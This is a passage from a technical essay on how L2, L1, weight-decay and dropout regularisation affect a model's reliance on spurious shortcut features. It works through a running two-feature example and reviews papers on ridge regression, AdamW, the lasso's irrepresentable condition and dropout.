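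As λ rises from zero, the loss on new data from the same population first falls, because the penalty reduces the errors that label noise causes, and then rises. Bombari and Mondelli's main theorem is that C is still increasing with λ at the value where this test loss is lowest. The proof requires enough examples relative to the number of inputs, and core components that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. An engineer who tunes λ in the usual way, by minimising the error on held-out data, therefore chooses a model that relies somewhat on the spurious feature. The running example has no conflict between minimising test loss and avoiding the spurious feature. Its best λ is zero, because it has no label noise and uses the whole population.

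The theorem establishes the direction of the effect but not its size. For a fixed number of inputs, the best λ shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows, and the reliance that the penalty creates shrinks with it. The conflict matters most when data are scarce enough for a substantial penalty to help.

The experiments agreed with the theory. On synthetic Gaussian data with d = 400, and on handwritten zeros and ones whose colour usually matched the digit, the test loss fell and C rose as λ increased through about 0.1. C peaked at a λ of about 1 for the Gaussian data and about 10 for the digits. Bombari and Mondelli then fixed λ at 1 and raised the largest variance in the spurious part of the Gaussian data. C rose and the test loss fell, so the model did better on ordinary tests as it became more dependent on the shortcut.

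They also used 10,000 real photographs of boats and trucks from CIFAR-10. They treated the central square of 22 by 22 pixels as the core part and the border, which fills slightly more than half of each picture, as the spurious part. They measured C by shuffling the centres among the borders. They added random noise to the border so that less of its variance lay in a few dominant directions. As they added more noise, C fell and the test loss rose. The division is crude because the hull of a large boat may extend into the border, so some of the measured reliance may be on the boat itself.

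A two-layer neural network behaved differently from linear regression in one respect. Its C stayed well above zero even with almost no penalty. Bombari and Mondelli explain this with a random features model, a network whose first layer stays fixed at random values while training adjusts only the second. When such a network is very wide, its predictions match those of ridge regression with an effective penalty of

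(2d/n) × (μ̃²/μ₁²) + (2d/(μ₁²p)) × λ

where p is the number of neurons, μ₁ measures the linear component of the neurons' response and μ̃ the nonlinear component. The first term remains when λ is zero. In an experiment with d = 400 and n = 2,000, the standard tanh response gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 and a clearly positive C. A nearly linear response gave about 0.005 and a C close to zero. Switching off the L2 penalty in a wide network may therefore leave a penalty in place, although the proof does not cover networks that train every layer.

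### A noisy core feature

Removing the penalty also doesn't stop the model from relying on s when its measurement of the core feature is imprecise. Suppose that, in the equal-scale version, an instrument adds independent noise with variance 0.5 to x. The best unpenalised weights are then 0.275 on the measured core and 0.652 on s. Both indicate x imperfectly, and their errors are unrelated, so combining them gives a better prediction than either alone. Ting discusses the weakening of a coefficient by noisy inputs, known as attenuation bias, and notes that such noise is common in astronomy.

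These weights give a mean squared error of 0.14 in the training population. A model using only the measured core would have an error of 0.33. If s then loses its connection with x, the first model's error rises to 0.99 and the second model's stays at 0.33. More data would not help, because the weights already describe the whole population.

An L2 penalty now reduces reliance on s, whose weight falls to 0.568 at λ = 0.1 and 0.322 at λ = 1. The weight on the measured core feature barely changes, at 0.305 and 0.284. The penalty creates reliance on s when the core feature is measured exactly and reduces it when the measurement is noisy enough, so an engineer cannot predict the effect without knowing how well the inputs capture the core feature.

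### L2 penalties under Adam

Under plain gradient descent, an L2 penalty has the same effect as multiplying each weight by a number slightly below 1 at every step. Engineers call this multiplication weight decay, and many software libraries have used the two names interchangeably. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) showed in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that the two methods differ under optimisers such as Adam.

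Let g be Adam's running average of the loss gradient for one weight and r the recent typical size of that gradient. Leaving aside the small contribution of the penalty to g and r, Adam with an L2 penalty makes the update

w ← w − η(g + λw)/r

Adam divides the gradient of the L2 penalty by r, as well as the gradient of the loss. If two weights both equal 1, their typical gradients are 10 and 0.1, and λ = 0.01, plain gradient descent would pull both towards zero with a strength of 0.01. Adam pulls the first with a strength of 0.001 and the second with a strength of 0.1. The weights of a shortcut with a strong gradient signal can therefore receive the least decay.

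The repair, AdamW, takes the penalty out of the division:

w ← w − η(g/r + λw)

Every weight now shrinks by the same proportion per step. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that if the divisors r stay fixed, AdamW behaves like an L2 penalty that scales each squared weight in proportion to its divisor. In the large-scale version of the running example, suppose the divisors stay at 1 for x and 5 for s, matching the features' scales. At λ = 1, AdamW ends at weights of (0.245, 0.566), compared with (0.181, 0.709) under the ordinary L2 penalty. The enlarged feature's advantage under the penalty has shrunk from a factor of twenty-five to a factor of five, but s still gets the larger weight.

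In practice, AdamW's divisors change during training. If they adapt freely and training on the whole noiseless population converges, Xie and Li's result from the previous section applies. At λ = 1, AdamW then only limits each raw weight to an absolute value of at most 1, which allows the solution (1, 0), where the model does not rely on s. Practical training does not meet these conditions, because random batches and noisy labels keep the gradients from shrinking to zero.

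The flaw in Adam with L2 is also less serious on simple problems than the two-weight example suggests. Dividing by r changes the size of a step but not where the total gradient is zero, so training to convergence on the running example would still reach the ridge solution. The unequal decay has a lasting effect on deep networks because training usually stops before convergence and the path it takes influences which of many possible solutions the model reaches.

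Loshchilov and Hutter tested AdamW on image classification in training runs of 100 to 1,800 passes through the data. AdamW reduced test error by about 15 per cent relative to Adam with an L2 penalty, and it did better under each of three learning-rate schedules. It also made the best λ less dependent on the learning rate. Because the test images came from the same source as the training images, the gain is evidence of less overfitting but provides little evidence about shortcuts.

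### Weight decay with normalisation layers

Most deep networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network. Batch normalisation, for example, subtracts the average of each neuron's input over a batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. Doubling all the weights that feed a neuron doubles both its input and the standard deviation, so the normalised result stays the same. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, pointed out that an L2 penalty on these weights cannot make the function simpler, because shrinking the weights can make the penalty arbitrarily small without changing any output.

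The penalty still affects training by changing the effective size of the steps. If the weights shrink by half, the gradient doubles. At the same learning rate, a step then moves the weights twice as far in absolute terms and four times as far relative to their length. The effective learning rate is thus η/‖w‖², where η is the learning rate and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector.

Noise in the gradients tends to lengthen the weights and decay shortens them, until the two effects balance. For plain gradient descent, van Laarhoven calculated that this happens at a length proportional to the fourth root of η/λ, which makes the effective learning rate, η/‖w‖², proportional to √(ηλ). Raising λ therefore speeds up learning, and halving η while doubling λ leaves the effective rate unchanged. Without decay, the weights keep growing and learning slows towards a halt.

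In van Laarhoven's tests on CIFAR-10, combinations of η and λ with the same effective rate had roughly the same test error. When he reset the weights to length 1 after every step, the effect of λ almost disappeared except at large values. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reported that, without decay, the effective learning rate of the first layer in a 32-layer image classifier fell to about a tenth over the first 50 passes through the data. The schedule of effective learning rates explained nearly all the benefit of weight decay in networks with batch normalisation.

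The length of the weights also depends on the learning-rate schedule, since engineers usually lower η during training while keeping λ fixed. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) reports that lowering λ in step with η keeps the sizes of the weights and gradients more stable than standard AdamW does. This fits van Laarhoven's calculation, in which the length depends on the ratio of η to λ.

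Suppose we add normalisation to the running example, so that the model divides its two weights by their joint length and multiplies the result by a separate, unpenalised scaling factor. The best direction is then (1, 0) for every λ, so the ridge penalty creates no reliance on s. It also gives no protection against chance patterns, because it no longer shrinks low-variance directions more than others.

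The L2 penalty still has some effect in real networks. The last layer often has no normalisation after it, and engineers can also penalise the scaling factors. Layer normalisation, which rescales all the neurons of a layer together for each example, cancels a change of scale only when the change applies to the layer's whole weight matrix.

### Weight decay in large language models

Developers train many language models on a single pass through a very large body of text, which leaves little opportunity to memorise particular passages. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared this with heavy repetition, using billion-parameter models that predict one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. On a single pass through 96 billion tokens, weight decay gave no benefit, and the models learned faster without it. When the models went through one billion tokens 96 times,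 removing decay severely worsened their loss on held-out text. Removing it did much less harm to diffusion language models, which fill in masked text instead of predicting the next token, though decay still improved their final results.

Repetition also changes how much decay is best. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters and up to 16 passes through the data. The simplest of their formulas estimates the extra loss from repetition as

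P × R × N/U

where R is the number of passes after the first, N the number of parameters and U the number of distinct tokens. The coefficient P measures the tendency to overfit. Raising λ from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70 per cent. Strong decay does not win at every scale, however, and the formula predicts the computing budget at which it overtakes the standard setting.

In other experiments, even larger values worked best. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a model with 300 million parameters did best with λ = 1.6 over 16 passes, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did best with λ = 3.2 over 8 passes. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also found that more repetition requires more decay, but especially in small models, with values up to 1.6 for 30 million parameters. The difference may arise because it holds the ratio of tokens to parameters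 fixed, so larger models also get more data. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) improved training on repeated text with a combination of three changes, one of which was decay on the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token.

These results are consistent with the view that weight decay defends against chance patterns. Each repetition gives a model another opportunity to memorise such patterns in its sample, and decay limits the harm this does. A shortcut present throughout the corpus also lowers the loss on held-out text, so these comparisons would not show whether decay weakens it.

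Decay can also affect how well a model learns later tasks. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained models with up to 4 billion parameters at various strengths of decay (λ) and then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on specific tasks. With 20 training tokens per parameter, λ between 0.5 and 1.0 gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning. With 140 tokens per parameter, the usual 0.1 gave the lowest loss, 2.609 compared with 2.621 at 0.3. Yet the model with λ = 0.3 did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning, so choosing λ by the loss before fine-tuning would have given worse results on these tasks.

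Han and colleagues also found that the gap between training and held-out loss narrowed steadily as λ rose. Linear classifiers predicted a passage's topic and sentiment more accurately from the internal activations of models with stronger decay. However, the classifiers measured only how easily this information could be extracted, and stronger decay may also make spurious features easier to extract.

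Weight decay also affected attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. Attention uses the product of two weight matrices, and an L2 penalty on both matrices amounts to a penalty on the product's singular values, the strengths of its separate directions, which can push the weakest directions to zero. At λ = 1.0, the effective number of directions fell by roughly half, while at the default of 0.1 it stayed near its maximum. Han and colleagues conjecture that this reduction keeps a model from fitting high-dimensional noise in its training text. A shortcut that occupies one or two strong directions would survive, as it does under ridge shrinkage.

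## L1 penalties and sparse models

The lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty, sets many weights to exactly zero, so it can remove a spurious feature from a model. It can also remove the core feature and keep the spurious one. Which features it keeps depends on their scales and the correlations among them.

### Soft thresholding

Take a single feature with mean zero and variance v, and let z be its covariance with the label. If z lies between −λ and λ, the weight stays at exactly zero because, as in the earlier one-weight example, the penalty would rise at least as fast as the error fell. If z exceeds λ, the weight settles where the slope of half the mean squared error, vw − z, cancels the penalty's slope of λ. *Lasso Regularization Paths for NARMAX Models via Coordinate Descent* (2017) writes the solution as

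w = S(z, λ)/v

where S(z, λ), the soft-thresholding operator, equals z − λ for z > λ, zero for z between −λ and λ, and z + λ for z < −λ. An L2 penalty shrinks a weight by a fraction and so never quite removes it, whereas soft thresholding subtracts a fixed amount from the covariance.

An L1 penalty works well against chance patterns in large samples. In the earlier example of 1,000 irrelevant blood measurements, the largest chance correlation was typically about 0.05 with 5,000 patients. If all variables have variance 1, λ = 0.1 would almost certainly give every irrelevant measurement a weight of zero. A useful measurement with a correlation of 0.5 would keep a weight of 0.4, provided it was uncorrelated with the others. With 50 patients, the largest chance correlation was typically 0.46, and a λ high enough to exclude it would also exclude a useful measurement with a correlation of 0.4.

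*Pathwise coordinate optimization* (2007) notes that the lasso thresholds each feature separately if the features are uncorrelated. For correlated features, the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes an algorithm that updates one weight at a time. For each weight, it subtracts the other features' contribution from the label and applies soft thresholding to what remains. It cycles through the features until the weights stop changing.

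### The running example with an L1 penalty

In the equal-scale version with λ = 0.5, the first update gives x a weight of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The remaining error is 0.5x, whose covariance with s is 0.45. This is below the threshold, so s gets no weight and the algorithm stops at (0.5, 0). If the algorithm updates s first, s starts with a weight of 0.4, but later rounds reduce it to zero and the result is the same. For any λ up to 1, the solution is (1 − λ, 0).

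In the large-scale version, x again starts with a weight of 0.5. The remaining error now has a covariance of 2.25 with the enlarged s, far above the threshold, so s gets a weight of 0.35 per standard deviation. Over the next rounds, the weight on x falls to 0.185 and then zero, while the weight on s rises to 0.63 and then 0.8.

| λ | Equal-scale weights (x, s) | Large-scale weights (x, s) |
|---|---|---|
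| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0.1 | (0.9, 0) | (0.568, 0.368) |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.8) |
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0.7) |

When the scales are equal, the defence succeeds completely. In the large-scale version, the L1 penalty discards the core feature once λ reaches about 0.23. Reliance on s peaks there at 0.85, compared with a maximum of 0.74 under the L2 penalty. At λ = 0.5, the mean squared error is 0.2 in the training population and rises to 1.64 if s loses its connection with x.

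### The irrepresentable condition

At a lasso solution, every feature with a nonzero weight has a covariance of exactly λ, in absolute value, with the remaining error. If only the core features have nonzero weights, a spurious feature that correlates with them will also correlate with the remaining error. The lasso gives the spurious feature a nonzero weight if its covariance with that error exceeds λ in absolute value.

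To check whether this will happen, regress the spurious feature on the core features and add up the coefficients, reversing the sign of any coefficient whose core feature has a negative true weight. The absolute value of the total must be less than 1. In symbols, the condition is

|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| < 1

for each spurious feature, where C₁₁ contains the covariances among the core features, C₂₁ those between the spurious and core features, and β₁ the true weights on the core features. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, called this the irrepresentable condition, because the core features must not be able to represent the spurious one too well. They proved that if the total stays below 1 by a fixed margin, a suitable λ makes the probability of selecting exactly the right features, with the right signs, approach 1 as the sample grows. If the condition fails, no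 choice of λ achieves this.

In the running example, the total is 0.9 with equal scales and 4.5 with s enlarged. The condition fails once the standard deviation of s reaches about 1.11.

When there is only one core feature, giving all features the same variance satisfies the condition unless a spurious feature correlates perfectly with the core one. With two core features, the condition can fail even when the variances are equal. Zhao and Yu simulated 1,000 examples with independent core features x₁ and x₂ and a spurious feature equal to ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ plus a little noise, with all three features having variance 1. When the true weights were 2 and 3, the two ⅔ coefficients added up to 4/3, and the lasso selected the spurious feature first and never dropped it. When the true weights were −2 and 3, their opposite signs made the coefficients cancel, and the lasso could exclude the spurious feature.

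Random correlations usually violate the condition when there are many features. Zhao and Yu generated 1,000 random covariance matrices for each of several problem sizes. With 8 features, 4 of them core, 33.8 per cent of the matrices satisfied the condition. With 32 features, 16 of them core, 1.3 per cent did, and with 64 features, 32 of them core, none did. The condition held more often when a smaller share of the features were core. With 4 core features out of 32, 83.1 per cent of the matrices satisfied it.

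*Model Selection for High-Dimensional Regression under the Generalized Irrepresentability Condition* (2013) points out that the condition limits the lasso, not feature selection in general. Zhao and Yu trace the problem to the lasso shrinking the core weights too much, which leaves an error that spurious features can help fit. *Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2012) recommends dropping small weights and refitting, or using the adaptive lasso, which penalises a feature less if a first estimate gave it a large weight. The review *Least angle and ℓ₁ penalized regression* (2008) suggests using the lasso only as a filter before a second round of selection.

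Filtering features with an L1 penalty helps only if the filter keeps the core feature. In the large-scale version, a first pass at λ = 0.1 followed by a refit without the penalty gives the correct solution, (1, 0). A first pass at λ = 0.5 drops the core feature and leaves only s, and refitting then raises the weight on s to 0.9.

### Standardising inputs and hidden features

Standardising the inputs to mean 0 and variance 1 again turns the large-scale version into the equal-scale one. Under an L1 penalty, this also works when 25 pixels all carry s, because splitting a weight among copies of a feature does not change the sum of the absolute weights.

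*The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (2025) fitted the lasso to real datasets after standardising the features and again after dividing each by its largest absolute value. The lasso selected different features under the two scalings, and for many types of data there is no natural choice between them.

The last layer of a deep network acts on hidden features that the earlier layers learn and keep changing. If the L1 penalty applies only to that layer, the network can double a hidden feature and halve its weight, which reduces the penalty without changing the output. Normalisation layers can fix the scale of each neuron, but a neuron may mix core and spurious features.

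Suppose two hidden neurons compute x + s and x − s from the equal-scale inputs, and a normalisation layer rescales both to variance 1. The label is then 0.975 times the first plus 0.224 times the second. The neurons are uncorrelated, so at λ = 0.3 the lasso subtracts 0.3 from the first weight and sets the second to zero. The output is 0.346x + 0.346s, so the model relies on s as much as on x. With the original inputs, the same penalty gives a weight of 0.7 on x and 0 on s. To avoid the problem, an engineer would have to find the combinations of neurons that separate x from s. Bombari and Mondelli could reduce the dominance of a few directions in the borders of their photographs because they had already decided which pixels were spurious.

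### A test of five penalties

Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, studied penalties on a final linear layer with three kinds of input. Known concepts, C, are properties that experts have identified as causes of the label, and a concept bottleneck extracts them. Unknown concepts, U, are causes that nobody has named. A pretrained model extracts them together with the third kind, shortcuts, S, and the engineer cannot tell U from S.

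The analysis covers five penalties. The L1 and L2 penalties apply only to the weights on U and S. The third, EYE (Expert Yielded Estimates), is a + √(a² + b²), where a is the sum of the absolute weights on U and S, and b² is the sum of the squared weights on C. Causal regularisation is an L2 penalty that divides each squared weight by the estimated probability that the feature causes the label. Causal effect regularisation divides by the estimated size of the feature's effect instead. The experiments left out causal regularisation because it is similar to causal effect regularisation and the data needed to train it were not public.

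In the synthetic data, the label was 4C₁ − 0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂, with all four concepts independent. Each experiment used one of three shortcuts, which became random noise in the test data. For causal effect regularisation, Hong and colleagues set the effect of the shortcut, S, to 0.001 by hand and all other effects to 1, so the method used information about the shortcut that the other penalties did not.

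All the penalties succeeded when S was 1.5C₁ − 0.5C₂. The known concepts supplied the same information without a penalty, so the model did not need S.

When S was −0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂, only causal effect regularisation succeeded. The label then equals 4C₁ + S, so S can replace both unknown concepts. With standardised inputs, the L1 penalty is 2.29 for using S and 3 for using U₁ and U₂, and L1 put all the weight on S. The same failure occurred in Zhao and Yu's simulation, where one spurious feature summarised two core ones. The L2 penalty divided the weight between S and the unknown concepts.

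The other penalties also failed when S was the label plus random noise. This probably depends on how long training lasted. The labels are an exact combination of C and U, so unpenalised regression at full convergence puts no weight on S. At the penalty strength used, 0.001, the exact L1 solution would also put no weight on S, and the L2 solution would take only about half a per cent of its prediction from S.

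Hong and colleagues penalised the first-layer weights of a neural network with ten neurons in that layer, and the penalties lost their effect even when S depended only on known concepts. They suggest that depth weakens the penalty and advise using simpler models. Later layers can compensate for small first-layer weights, which may partly explain why the penalties lost their effect.

The tests on real datasets had mixed results:

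- Colored-MNIST asks whether a handwritten digit is below 5. Its colour matched the answer in training and the opposite answer in testing. The penalties worked at suitable strengths. Raising the strength from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the AUC, the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, by nearly 0.9.
- In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. Negation words accompanied contradiction in training and the opposite label in testing. Strengths above 0.01 reduced the weights on the shortcut but also harmed the predictions.
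- For MIMIC, a set of intensive-care records, the model predicted the length of a patient's stay. Hong and colleagues generated ten shortcuts from the length of stay itself, and the penalties struggled to remove them.

The penalties had an unusual advantage in the first two tests, because the known concepts came from models trained on data without the shortcut. An engineer with such data could train on it directly. In MIMIC, the "known" concepts were the 12 of 19 variables whose correlation with the length of stay exceeded 0.1, a criterion that a real shortcut would also meet.

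### Can an L2 penalty increase reliance on a shortcut?

Proposition 1 of Hong and colleagues states that an L2 penalty never increases the absolute weight on a shortcut, and that this is not guaranteed for L1 or EYE. The running example contradicts the claim about L2. In its equal-scale version, with x as an unknown concept and s as the shortcut, the weight on s is zero without a penalty and 0.225 with an L2 penalty at λ = 0.1.

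The error is in the last step of the proof. The proof rotates the features to their principal directions and correctly shows that an L2 penalty shrinks the weight along each one. It then treats these directional weights as the weights on individual features. But the weight on a feature is a sum of contributions from several directions, which can have opposite signs. In the ridge solution of the running example, both contributions to the weight on s shrink but no longer cancel, so the weight grows. The argument would be valid if the features were uncorrelated, but then S would not be a shortcut for U.

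The synthetic results also contradict the proposition. In another test, Hong and colleagues varied the correlation between S and U in training and measured the mean squared error after S became random.

| Correlation of S and U | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.756 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.197 | 0.000 |
| 0.15 | 0.550 | 0.000 | 0.598 | 1.575 | 0.000 |
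| 0.33 | 0.332 | 0.000 | 1.318 | 4.301 | 0.000 |
| 0.41 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 1.480 | 5.891 | 0.000 |

Training error was close to zero throughout, so the test error mainly reflects the weight on S. L2 did worse than no penalty at correlations of 0.15 and above, while L1 never did. However, the unpenalised results are a weak baseline. The test is described as adding noise to S, but the near-zero training error and large test errors imply that S was almost an exact combination of the other features. Many sets of weights then fit equally well, and which set training reaches depends on the starting weights.

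Proposition 2 gives conditions under which each penalty removes the shortcut. For S = δ₁C + δ₂U with positive coefficients, the L1 condition is δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1, which is essentially the irrepresentable condition again. Standardising does not generally make this sum exactly 1, although Hong and colleagues say it does. If C and U are uncorrelated and all three features have variance 1, then δ₁² + δ₂² = 1, so the sum is above 1 because both coefficients are positive. With equal coefficients it is 1.41, and L1 favours the shortcut even after standardisation.

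Causal effect regularisation avoids these failures only if its estimates are accurate. In the equal-scale version, penalty coefficients of 0.1 on x and 100 on s give weights of 0.908 on x and 0.001 on s. If the estimates are swapped, the weights are 0.003 on x and 0.816 on s.

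## Dropout

Dropout randomly switches off some of a neural network's neurons or inputs during training. In a linear model, on average it acts like an L2 penalty adjusted to each feature's scale. A large scale therefore no longer gives a shortcut the advantage it has under ordinary L2 and L1 penalties. A shortcut still benefits from a high correlation with the core feature and from being present in many inputs at once.

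### Random masks and rescaling

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced dropout to reduce overfitting in large networks with little training data. For each training example, the training algorithm draws a random mask with one entry per neuron. Each entry is 1 with probability p, called the keep probability, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm multiplies each neuron's output by its mask entry, so a zero removes the neuron for that example. It then calculates the loss and gradients using the remaining neurons.

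After training, the network runs without masks. With p = 0.5, twice as many neurons are active as during training, so each layer would receive inputs about twice as large. Hinton and colleagues corrected this by halving the weights. *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019) describes a variant called inverted dropout, which instead divides the surviving outputs by p during training. A neuron with an output of 3 then contributes either 6 or 0 during training, which averages 3, so the weights need no correction afterwards.

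A network with N neurons has 2ᴺ possible masks, each defining a smaller network that shares its weights with the others. The full network approximates an average of all these smaller networks. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, tested this approximation on handwritten digits and had to average the predictions of about 50 randomly drawn smaller networks to match the accuracy of a single pass through the full network. They often found it best to keep about half of the hidden neurons and 80 per cent of the inputs.

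### Equivalence with an L2 penalty

In linear regression, we can calculate the average effect of dropping inputs exactly. With inverted dropout, the output for one example is Σ wⱼmⱼxⱼ/p, where mⱼ is the mask entry for input j. Since mⱼ/p has mean 1, the average output over all masks is the ordinary output, Σ wⱼxⱼ. The variance of mⱼ/p is p(1 − p)/p² = (1 − p)/p, and the mask entries are independent, so the variance of the output is (1 − p)/p × Σ wⱼ²xⱼ².

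The expected squared error equals the squared error of the average output plus this variance. If the features have mean zero, averaging xⱼ² over the data gives the variance vⱼ of feature j. Training with dropout therefore minimises, on average,

½ × mean squared error + ½ × (1 − p)/p × Σ vⱼwⱼ²

This is ridge regression with λ = (1 − p)/p and an extra factor vⱼ on each squared weight. Srivastava and colleagues derive the same result. The penalty strength λ is 0.25 at p = 0.8, 1 at p = 0.5, and 4 at p = 0.2.

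The factor vⱼ has the same effect as standardising every input before applying the penalty. If an input is uncorrelated with the others, its weight shrinks to v/(v + λv) = p times its unpenalised value, whatever its variance. Plain ridge shrinkage removes most of the chance fitting along low-variance directions, but dropout removes less of it. In the earlier example with 100 noisy labels, an L2 penalty reduced the typical error along the low-variance direction from 1 to about 0.09. If that direction is a separate input, dropout at p = 0.5 reduces the error only from 1 to 0.5.

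### The running example with dropout

Dropout at p = 0.5 gives the weights (0.373, 0.282) in both the equal-scale and large-scale versions of the running example. The ordinary L2 penalty of the same strength gave the same weights in the equal-scale version but (0.181, 0.709) in the large-scale version. Under dropout, the fivefold scale gives s no advantage because the penalty on its raw weight rises twenty-five-fold, along with its variance.

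A higher correlation still increases the weight on s, as it did under the L2 penalty. At p = 0.5, the weight on s would be 0.133 if the correlation were 0.5, and 0.328 if it were 0.99, almost as much as the 0.338 on x. Stronger dropout does not reliably reduce reliance on s. At the original correlation of 0.9, reliance rises as the keep probability falls to about 0.7, which matches the earlier peak at λ = 0.44, and then declines as the keep probability falls further.

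### Co-adaptation and cues spread over many inputs

Hinton and colleagues argue that dropout works by preventing co-adaptation, in which a neuron is useful only in combination with several specific others. Neurons trained together can come to correct one another's errors on the training examples, but these corrections often fail on new data. With dropout, any of a neuron's partners may be absent, so it has to be useful in many different combinations. As evidence, Srivastava and colleagues compared networks trained with and without dropout to reconstruct handwritten digits. Individual neurons in the dropout network seemed to detect strokes, edges and spots, while most neurons in the other network did not appear to detect anything meaningful on their own.

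Dropout does not necessarily stop a model from relying on a single cue such as a blue background. It would often delete a cue that occupied a single input, but a background occupies many inputs, and random deletion rarely removes them all.

In the earlier case, 25 pixels all carry the same value of s, and one input carries x. At p = 0.5, a mask deletes x half the time but deletes all 25 copies of s only about once in 33 million draws. Spreading the weight over the copies also cuts dropout's penalty on relying on s to a twenty-fifth of its single-copy value, as it does under the L2 penalty. The table shows the solutions at p = 0.5 for different numbers of copies, with each feature's weights summed over its copies.

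| Inputs carrying x | Inputs carrying s | Total weights (x, s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0.373, 0.282) |
| 1 | 25 | (0.181, 0.709) |
| 25 | 1 | (0.937, 0.028) |
| 25 | 25 | (0.847, 0.133) |

With 25 copies of s and one of x, dropout gives the same weights as the ordinary L2 penalty did in the large-scale version. Dropout therefore favours whichever feature is spread over more inputs, and it protects the core feature only when the object fills more of the picture than the background does. Deleting all 25 copies together would restore the result in the first row of the table, but an engineer would need to know which inputs belong together.

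Srivastava and colleagues consider a related worry, that a network might defeat dropout by making many copies of each hidden neuron. They dismiss this as a poor solution, comparing it to sending a message over a noisy line by repeating it. Their argument concerns copies that use up neurons the network could have used for something else, whereas the copies in a large background are already in the data.

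Preventing co-adaptation can also put a core feature that depends on several neurons at a disadvantage against a shortcut that needs only one. Suppose a network recognises a boat only when three neurons, for the hull, the mast and the sail, are all active. At p = 0.5, all three survive in one-eighth of dropout masks, while a single neuron that detects water survives in half.

However, dropout does not disrupt every co-adapted solution. In the previous section's example, the contributions of s to the output cancel between two hidden neurons, x + s and x − s. The neurons are uncorrelated, so dropout at p = 0.5 halves both weights and the output becomes 0.5x, which still does not rely on s. The L1 penalty destroyed this cancellation. The effect of dropout on a shortcut therefore depends on how the hidden layer represents the shortcut, and in a real network that representation changes during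 training.

### Rare features in logistic models

Dropout behaves differently in classification. A logistic model turns a weighted sum of the features, z, into a probability q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) that the label is 1. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, showed that dropping inputs adds a penalty to the loss of such a model. The penalty is approximately

½ × (1 − p)/p × Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) xᵢⱼ² wⱼ²

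where i runs over the training examples and j over the features. The new factor, qᵢ(1 − qᵢ), is the curvature of the loss. Random noise in z raises the average loss by about half the curvature times the variance of the noise. In linear regression the curvature is always 1, which gives the earlier penalty. In a logistic model it is 0.25 when the prediction is evenly balanced, at q = 0.5, and only 0.0099 when q = 0.99.

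The penalty is lighter on features that are rare but decisive. An example in which feature j is zero adds nothing to the penalty on wⱼ, and the other examples add little if the model makes a confident prediction whenever the feature is present. Suppose one word appears in 4 per cent of documents, with value 1, and the model assigns a probability of 0.99 whenever it appears. Another feature has the value 0.2 in every document, and the predicted probabilities are around 0.5. Both features have the same average square, 0.04, but for weights of equal size the penalty is about 25 times as large on the second, whereas an ordinary L2 penalty would be the same for both.

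Wager and colleagues add that dropout favours a rare feature only if other features appear with it and support the same prediction, so that together they make the prediction confident. They tested this in a simulation with 50 useful features, each present in 4 per cent of examples and arranged in groups of ten that appeared together. Another 1,000 features were always present but irrelevant. All features had the same average square, so standardisation alone could not explain any advantage for dropout. After training on 75 examples, logistic regression with dropout was 73 per cent accurate on test examples that contained useful features, compared with 66 per cent with an L2 penalty. Over all test examples, most of which contained no useful feature, the figures were 55 and 53 per cent.

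Documents contain many rare but informative words, and dropout beat the L2 penalty by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points on all six text-classification datasets that Wager and colleagues tried. They trained the dropout models with the approximate penalty instead of random masks.

A shortcut can also be rare and decisive, like the copyright watermark on some of the horse images in the first section. The penalty does not depend on the labels or on whether a feature is core, so it would penalise the watermark as lightly as an informative word. The true penalty would be somewhat larger than the formula implies, because the approximation tends to underestimate it when predictions are very confident.

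### Replacing dropout with a penalty in deep networks

The equivalence with an L2 penalty does not carry over simply to deep networks. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fitted L2 penalty could replace dropout in ten networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network had three hidden layers of 256 neurons and was trained with a keep probability of 0.7. After training, they switched dropout off and measured the gradient of the loss. If an L2 penalty had produced the final weights, its gradient would exactly cancel this one, so they chose the penalty coefficient that came closest to cancelling it. They then retrained each network from the same initial weights, using the fitted penalty instead of dropout.

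The penalty did not recover the performance of the original networks. Median test accuracy was 98.345 per cent with dropout, 97.86 per cent with neither defence and 97.85 per cent with the fitted penalty. The penalised network did worse than its dropout counterpart in all ten pairs, by an average of 0.508 percentage points, although every network classified all its training examples correctly.

The fitted coefficients were all around one billionth, so the penalised networks trained almost as if they had no penalty. The experiment therefore shows that a ridge penalty fitted this way does not reproduce dropout, but a larger coefficient might have done better. Rudoler and colleagues also used a single coefficient for all the weights, without the variance factors that appear even in the linear case. They conclude that a single ridge coefficient cannot fully describe dropout's effects, which depend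 on the data.

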